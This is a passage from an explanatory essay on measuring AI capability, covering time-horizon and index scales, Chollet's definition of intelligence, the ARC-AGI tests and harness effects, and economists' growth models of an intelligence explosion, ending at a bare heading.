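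If two measures rank models in the same order, some order-preserving rescaling converts one into the other. Plotting each model's value on one measure against its value on the other and joining the points gives this rescaling. Whether a trend is exponential therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as on the models, as it did for Hutter's two ways of scoring chess programs.

The real measures rank models in nearly the same order. Ho and colleagues fitted an exponential conversion from capability to time horizon using about 60% of the models that METR had evaluated, then tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The conversion gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5.

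The curves differ because Epoch and METR report ability on different scales. Both formulas apply σ to the difference between ability and difficulty. Epoch reports the ability itself, while METR measures difficulty as the logarithm of the time people need and then converts ability back into minutes. If METR reported log₂(h) instead of h, its exponential curve would become nearly straight. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, calls the two graphs "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

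Nobody can yet check whether this relationship still holds for the newest models. If four index points still corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, GPT-6 Astra's index would imply a horizon of about three days of continuous work. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours in the spring of 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

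### Changes of pace

Even the steady slope of the index depends on the choice of the function σ. Lewis argues that this choice determines how far apart two models are, much as test makers' use of a bell curve determines the gaps between IQ scores. A different function could stretch some gaps and shrink others. Ho and colleagues tried one that rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% and is flat on either side, and it fitted the data about equally well.

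A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than gradual acceleration is. Suppose the index gains 7 points a year until it reaches 138, then 14 points a year. If the horizon doubles with every four points, it grows at about 34 minutes a year just before the change and 68 minutes a year just after, so its pace also doubles. Any smooth rescaling preserves this ratio because it stretches both rates equally at the moment of the change. With gradual acceleration, a different scale can straighten the curve.

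Ho and colleagues found a possible change of this kind around April 2024, when the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's data showed a similar break that year, with the doubling time falling from seven months to about four. Lewis warns that both breaks could come from the benchmarks, in which case METR's data would not be independent confirmation. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the best current models, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models. The set of benchmarks in the index also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index would include seven more.

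Ho and colleagues tested their method in simulations. When the data were moderately noisy, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed, so it can prompt a closer look but cannot establish that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of AI progress taking months or less. Applying that definition requires an estimate of how fast AI would otherwise have advanced, which also depends on the scale. Extending the table's index in a straight line puts an eighth model at 154, which corresponds to a horizon of 448 minutes. Someone who instead assumes that the horizon will gain another 112 minutes expects only 336 minutes, and would regard 448 as an acceleration.

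### Units that mean something outside the test

As Epoch AI acknowledges, an index value on its own is "an abstract number". It becomes informative only when someone converts it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. METR's measure has the advantage that a minute of skilled work means something without any benchmark. But a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do everything an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks require little knowledge of a particular workplace, so METR compares the model to a new employee or an outside contractor.

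It is also unclear whether a model with twice the time horizon has twice the ability. Lewis points out that if ability grew in proportion to minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts that of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, a gain of 400 minutes in roughly three months. Few people who used both models would say that this step was more than half of all progress in AI.

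Games have a more natural unit of ability. On one scale, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, so Lewis accepts that "twice as strong" has a clear meaning in games. That meaning doesn't carry over to other work. A program that writes better code than its rival in 999 comparisons out of 1,000 may be only slightly better each time, and customers might hardly notice the difference.

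The computing power needed to train a model to a given level is a more useful unit for studying an intelligence explosion. Measuring it requires judging whether two models are equally capable, but not how much better one is than the other, so rescaling the index makes little difference. Reducing it also has practical consequences, because a developer who needs half as much computing power can train an equally capable model on half as many chips or train two at once.

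Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The estimate depends on how quickly capability rises with computing power, and the three families of models they used to measure this gave results from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction. When they directly compared models of roughly equal capability, the yearly reduction ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. With errors this large, AI systems could double the pace of software progress and we might not see the change in these data.

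## Tests built from problems the system has not seen

Ilić and Gignac could not tell whether their general factor measured how well models handle something new or how much the models had already learned. Separating the two requires problems the models have not seen before. Chollet, who argued in 2017 that intelligence makes sense only with respect to a specific problem, has since helped create three tests made of unseen problems. The tests are based on a definition of intelligence he published in 2019.

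### Skill compared with what it took to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after 45,000 years of simulated play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for players who were not champions to find reliable ways to beat it.

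He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. His formula treats the solution to a task as a computer program, measures its length in bits, and uses four terms:

- Scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that reflects how much people care about it.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has when it starts.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, as a share of the same solution.
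- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the shortest program that handles every practice case.

Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if positive", but the next point, −0.1, is also labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. If the actual rule had been "true if positive", the shorter program would have been correct, so this learner too depends on its inductive bias.

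The intelligence of a system over a scope is then

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

where ω is the value of the task, θ is the required skill, GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. C is a possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses after which the system reaches the required skill, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score.

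Suppose two learners always reach the required skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.4 / 0.4, or 1. The second has trained on similar tasks, so it starts with priors of 0.6 and needs experience of 0.2, which gives 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The second learner picks up the task faster, but by Chollet's formula it is half as intelligent. The formula leaves out computing power, though Chollet mentions that others could count it against a learner too.

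### A chosen scope instead of all problems

Chollet no longer uses the no-free-lunch theorem to deny that general intelligence exists. He points out that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, which isn't true of the tasks that matter in our universe. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every agent on a single absolute scale. He argues that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, and that people can meaningfully assess it only on tasks relevant to people.

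He keeps much of his 2017 position here. He still considers human intelligence highly specialised, and "general" only in a limited sense. For example, people can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest point. Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. A general hospital is general only within medicine, so the phrase is not contradictory, but someone has to state the limits.

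Chollet has also changed other parts of his 2017 position. A scope can now contain infinitely many tasks, and he sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be an upper bound. He allows that people may build systems that generalise better than they do, or over a broader scope. His definition therefore gives no reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, and his only remaining argument against one is about bottlenecks.

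Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that Chollet's formula uses program lengths, which depend on the programming language. If the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, the generalisation difficulty is 1/100. In a language that adds a million bits to every program, the difficulty is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. The extra bits would hardly matter for a solution a billion bits long, but puzzles like Chollet's probably have short solutions. Gurevich adds that no program can even approximate these lengths to within a fixed error, and that Chollet proves no theorems about his formula.

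Gurevich nevertheless likes the informal definition and doubts that it needs the mathematics. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked him what phenomenon in the world Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet says only that his definition is meant to be useful, so its value depends largely on whether tests based on it predict anything else.

### From grids to games

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. In one puzzle, the input contains several small shapes, some repeated, and the output is the shape that appears most often. The solver has to group the coloured squares into separate objects, notice which ones match, and count them. If the most common shape were also the smallest in every demonstration, the rule "keep the smallest"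 would fit the demonstrations too, but might fail on the new grid.

Chollet left words, arrows and pictures of real things out of the puzzles. They are meant to rely only on assumptions that people may be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. His evidence that people could solve them was limited to three people with high IQs, at least one of whom had solved each puzzle. He acknowledged that he had not established whether scores predicted success at anything else.

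ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grids but has harder rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it as a response to systems that had beaten the first test by using more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, tested the new puzzles on more than 400 people and kept the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts.

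ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the foundation uses for its evaluations, and 55 more for a competition. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that the player sees the current state and chooses one action at each step. Restarting a level also counts as an action. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

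The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, gives the score for a completed level as

(human actions / player's actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 scores 25% and one who takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking is free.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation later tested about 500 members of the public and changed the baseline to roughly the median among those who completed the level. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch, and the revised scoring raised that result to 0.50%, the best of any frontier model.

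So an average person would score below 100%. Someone who finishes every level but takes 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline would get about 51%, and people who give up score less. OpenAI, which had an interest in the comparison, estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### Results by date

On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% fourteen months later. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to well over 50% in about six months. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies.

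| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% |

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

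ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness. An EconoTimes news report (2026) still gave both scores in late October.

### What a harness does

A language model needs software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its chosen action, and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. The same model can therefore have access to much more of a game's history with one harness than with another.

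OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after two changes to how the test handled the model's memory. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of that too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old material with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. With these changes, the model also wrote only a sixth as much text.

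Astra's two scores differ for the same reason. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between actions and uses compaction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

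Dismissing the higher score would be wrong, though, because both settings are general features that OpenAI offers to all its customers, and neither contains any hints about the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would do badly too. In July, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings as long as developers report them and their cost, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

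A harness built for one game may not help a model with another. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had designed the harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly reflected the designers' intelligence, a problem Chollet warned about in 2019.

### Three explanations for the rise

The models may have become better at learning unfamiliar things. The strongest evidence is how few actions Astra needed. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. As it played, it also wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation it made up. When another harness let it run code, it wrote programs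 for individual games, such as a maze solver to which it added separate modules for combat and for moving guards. In Chollet's terms, it was producing a new skill program for each task.

But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains in the game. Chollet's formula also counts priors, and nobody knows how much of each solution Astra already had from its training. Astra could resemble the learner with priors of 0.6, which needs less practice than the other learner but scores lower.

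**Training aimed at the format.** Developers could see the public games and train their models on similar ones. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how well a model can score on the grid puzzles after this kind of training. The company trained a tiny model of 75 million parameters only on ARC puzzles, in about four hours on one chip. By the company's account, the model solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2, so its skill did not carry over well even to harder puzzles of the same type.

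There is some evidence of a similar effect in a large model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre. But Witness is only one small benchmark, and its results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

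A model might solve more puzzles by working longer on each. This mattered in the earlier tests, where *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost by more than a thousandfold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

Computation explains little of Astra's near-perfect score. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none and 99.9% with it set to high, and the high-effort run cost less ($18,817 against $23,457). With the Standard harness, increasing the effort from low to maximum raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the cost by almost a third, presumably because good plans shorten the games. Astra was still expensive, at about $340 a game in the $18,817 run, while the foundation paid its human testers less than $18.

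A fourth possibility is that one weak skill had kept the models' scores low. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend more on how well a system perceives the grid than on how well it plans. If so, better perception could raise scores a lot without much change in reasoning.

### What would happen on the next test

A low starting score on the next ARC test would not be enough to show that AI systems fail to generalise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the foundation chooses problems that current models fail. That choice and the harness both contributed to the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% on one test and its 7.8% on the one after it.

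Results from before developers can adapt to the new format would be more informative. If models have become broadly better at learning, those that improved most on ARC-AGI-3 should also do best on the new problems and on private tests that nobody designed around the models' weaknesses. If they were trained for ARC-AGI-3's format, the leaders should lose most of their advantage and recover it only after companies have seen examples of the new one. If computation is the main cause, an older model given enough of it should come close to a newer one, and gains should be small when the amount of computation is fixed.

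Broader ability and training for the format have probably both contributed, but in unknown proportions. The proportions matter for an intelligence explosion. A machine that can learn an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves might also learn an unfamiliar kind of experiment quickly. A machine that depends on training for each format would need someone to supply new practice problems whenever its research changed direction, though AI systems might learn to write those problems themselves.

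### What the foundation and Chollet now claim

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model "a meaningful step change". In its own post, the foundation says that Astra is progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite goal, which is rarely true of research.

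Chollet reviewed that post before publication. He now treats general intelligence as something a machine could have, within the scope of what people can learn. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, he argued that if ordinary people can do a task without help, a true AGI should not need human guidance for it. He has moved a long way from his 2017 position, but without withdrawing his argument about bottlenecks.

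The foundation is considering how its next benchmarks could test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already refer to an ARC-AGI-4 that would test open-ended innovation. By Chollet's definition, a test of self-improvement would have to check whether a system can build a successor that learns new tasks from less information than the original system needs. A successor that did better only because it had more training data would be more skilled but no more intelligent. This difference might not slow an intelligence explosion, because Good's loop requires only that the machine be skilled at design, however it acquired that skill.

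## Growth models of AI that does AI research

Good's loop requires only a machine skilled at design. Economists' models of the loop likewise have no term for general intelligence. Their main terms are the amount of research done and the efficiency of AI software.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define efficiency as the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. Measuring efficiency this way does not require a scale of intelligence.

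### The growth equation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. If S is the level of software and R is the research input, then

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

where a is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as much research input makes software improve twice as fast. If λ is below 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and research input stays the same, growth halves every time software doubles.

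If research input doubles, growth in S speeds up at first, then slows as improvements get harder. It returns to its old rate once S has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β, which economists call r, is therefore the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input.

While people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, R depends on S. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S gives

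growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

This derivation does not involve medicine, chess or common sense. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. They add in a footnote that the intelligence of AI would also explode if it rises without limit as effective computing power grows, but the equation does not need this extra assumption.

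Breadth is part of the model's starting point. Davidson and Houlden begin with AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Such a system needs whatever mix of abilities AI research takes, and we cannot determine from the equation how broad that mix is.

### Two worked cases

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.87 when r is 1.25 and about 1.19 when r is 0.8.

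| Doubling | Months it takes, r = 1.25 | Total months | Months it takes, r = 0.8 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 46 | 24 | 87 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 70 | 57 | 295 |
| 20th | 0.9 | 87 | 323 | 1,966 |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times more efficient. They take a little over seven years in the first case and 164 years in the second, although the two values of r are close.

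In the first case the total never passes 12 / (1 − 0.87), which is about 93 months with the unrounded factor. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so S becomes infinite at month 93, which is Hutter's singularity. Yudkowsky's 1996 example, in which the doubling time halves at every step, is the special case where β is zero and improvements never get harder to find.

The equation sets no ceiling on software and no minimum time for a doubling, so month 93 isn't a forecast. All the doublings after the twentieth would together take about six months. The fortieth would take less than two days, while the largest training runs now take months. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling. Each time software doubles, they subtract a constant from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when software can improve no further.

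The first case changes a great deal if r starts at 1.25 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling. In that case, r reaches 1 after five doublings and zero after 25. The doubling time shrinks from 12 months to just under eight, then lengthens. Software still becomes some 30 million times more efficient, but progress never reaches twice its initial pace.

Limits on parallel work can also slow the process without stopping it. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.25, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the total time converges to 179 months instead of 93. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that such limits could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

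### A jump in speed at the start

Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of progress in months, which does not require r to be above 1. Replacing a few hundred researchers with a far larger and faster AI workforce would speed up research immediately, before any feedback. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this initial speed-up would be between twofold and 32-fold, with a median of eightfold.

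They estimate that effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, has grown about tenfold a year, and they attribute half of the resulting AI progress to software. An eightfold speed-up in software alone would then produce four years of ordinary AI progress in one year, if the faster pace held steady. If r were 0.8 and λ were 1, progress would start slowing at once, but the first year would still bring a little over two years' worth. Showing that r is below 1 would therefore rule out runaway growth, but not a year or two of very fast progress.

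Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) do this for several fields. For computer algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems rose by about 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That makes r about 4, though they warn against relying on this figure because few of the programmers worked on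 these algorithms.

| Estimate | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software while hardware also grows | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software with hardware fixed | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software with hardware fixed | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All research inputs growing together | about 1 |

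Eth and Davidson raised their estimate because measures of efficiency leave out many of the ways models improve. For example, a model that can hold a conversation is more useful than a predecessor that can't, even if both take the same computing power to train. They then lowered the estimate because all of the measured progress happened while the amount of hardware was also growing quickly. More hardware allows more experiments, so dividing progress by the number of researchers credits them with progress that came from the added hardware.

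The last row puts software exactly on the border, at r = 1, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input, including people and chips for experiments, have both tripled every year. But the estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for training at small scale, to tenfold a year. With the same growth in research input, r would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

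Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. This follows almost directly from the range they chose for r. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58% of it above 1, where progress accelerates. If they had started the range at 0.2, the chance would have been 44%. The 60% therefore reflects the two researchers' judgement of which values are plausible, and the data behind it are not enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

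### Ideas that get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that each further gain takes more researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

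An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. In the growth equation, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Over those four decades, chips went through about 21 doublings, while the number of researchers went through just over four. So r was about 5, even though people cite the industry as the standard case of diminishing returns. Chip-making didn't explode, because better chips did not produce more chip researchers. People had to train for the job, and companies had to build factories.

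Thorstad relies on this evidence in his 2024 philosophy journal article, *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that people who expect sustained acceleration bear a heavy burden of proof, and that such acceleration is unlikely because of bottlenecks and because new ideas get harder to find. The chip figures support his argument about new ideas less than they seem to.

Another of his arguments fits the equation better. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence responds to resources in the same way, a thousandfold increase in software efficiency could bring a much smaller increase in intelligence.

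AI benchmarks follow a similar pattern. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows by a factor of e, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The index can still accelerate if the doublings come faster. In the worked example with r = 1.25, it would gain 4.5 points in the first year and about five points a month by the twentieth doubling.

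Thorstad's argument is stronger against another step, the assumption that R is proportional to S. Suppose that software twice as efficient yields only 1.4 times as much useful research, because the extra AI researchers are no wiser than the first ones. R is then proportional to the square root of S, and growth accelerates only if r is above 2 instead of 1. Most of Davidson and Houlden's range for r is below 2.

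### Linear science and exponential economies

Chollet's main evidence for diminishing returns is the history of science, which he considers the closest existing thing to a self-improving superhuman AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described a study by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past century or more. If scientific progress were exponential, later decades should contain more significance than earlier ones. By Chollet's account, significance stayed flat over time in physics, biology and medicine. He argued that counts of papers and patents do rise exponentially, but that they measure how many people work in science rather than what they achieve.

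In his essay, Chollet concluded that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky replied in the MIRI post that world GDP refutes this. He argued that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time without, for example, running out of wheat in 1200, so every input it needs has either kept up or become unnecessary.

He is right about the general claim, but he broadly agrees that recent science has progressed at a linear pace. He blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to slow down a single unified machine, and he also thinks physics may be running out of things to discover. He offers little evidence for either explanation.

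Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale, as it did with AI benchmarks. Progress in chips, for example, looks exponential if you count components but steady if you count doublings. Experts who rate the significance of discoveries may well use a scale closer to doublings. If so, Chollet's flat graph is compatible with exponential progress.

GDP growth is evidence against Chollet's claim about exponential growth, but it does not show that r is above 1 or support an explosion. An economy that grows by 3% every year is growing exponentially, but its growth rate isn't rising, and rich countries have needed ever more researchers to maintain that rate.

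The history of science is also a poor test of what happens when AI does the research. Science improves its own tools, but it has never doubled the number of scientists by making them twice as efficient. That number, which determines R in the equation, has depended on birth rates, schools and budgets. Flat output from growing input is evidence that β is large, which matters for AI too, but it doesn't show what happens once R depends on S.

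### Compute as a bottleneck

AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. If the number of chips is fixed, progress depends on how well more thinking can make up for the limit on experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, thinking and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, for example because careful researchers choose better experiments. When σ is below 1, adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

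Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power eventually caps research input no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth then explodes only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion on their own.

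They tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted towards computing power as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their first model gives σ as 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. A company that trains an AI model ten times larger would need experiments ten times larger, and each one would cost more even though chips are cheaper. This gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

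So the same 27 yearly observations can imply either that computing power is hardly a bottleneck or that it is an absolute one. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in each company and year and assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

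Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around the bottleneck. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, greater efficiency doesn't let a company run more experiments at the scale of the best models. If efficiency rises tenfold, an experiment of a given size needs a tenth of the computing power, but the best models also become ten times larger in effective terms.

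Which model is better depends on whether results from small experiments hold for large AI models, and some evidence suggests they often don't. Cunningham and colleagues report research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that much algorithmic progress helps mainly at large scale. In an extreme version of this, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. If that level is 100, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 makes an AI model ten times better, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer gets more chips.

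Davidson and Houlden take a middle position, setting σ to exactly 1. Adding AI researchers then always helps, but doubling their number less than doubles research input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) make the same assumption and estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the input. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research input by only 26%. This cuts the effective value of r by about two-thirds, to below 1. Ho and Whitfill want AI companies to settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their results.

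More chips would also ease the bottleneck. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model. They expect it to be slower than the software loop because it depends on sales, construction and chip factories.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

All these models start once AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. They also criticise Good's word "unquestionably", because a machine that can design better machines may still face diminishing returns or a bottleneck.

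Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- the return to research, which is r for all research inputs together
- the increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable
- the increase in capability when software becomes more efficient

The product has to exceed 1. They take the first quantity as 1 and the third as the 6.5 index points mentioned above, so the second has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

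Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities a little over half the required value. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research also depends on computing power, so the true product is probably lower.

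This is the most direct evidence that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but it is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold could also be wrong. If r were 2 instead of 1, 8% per point would be enough.

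### Narrow gains and short spurts

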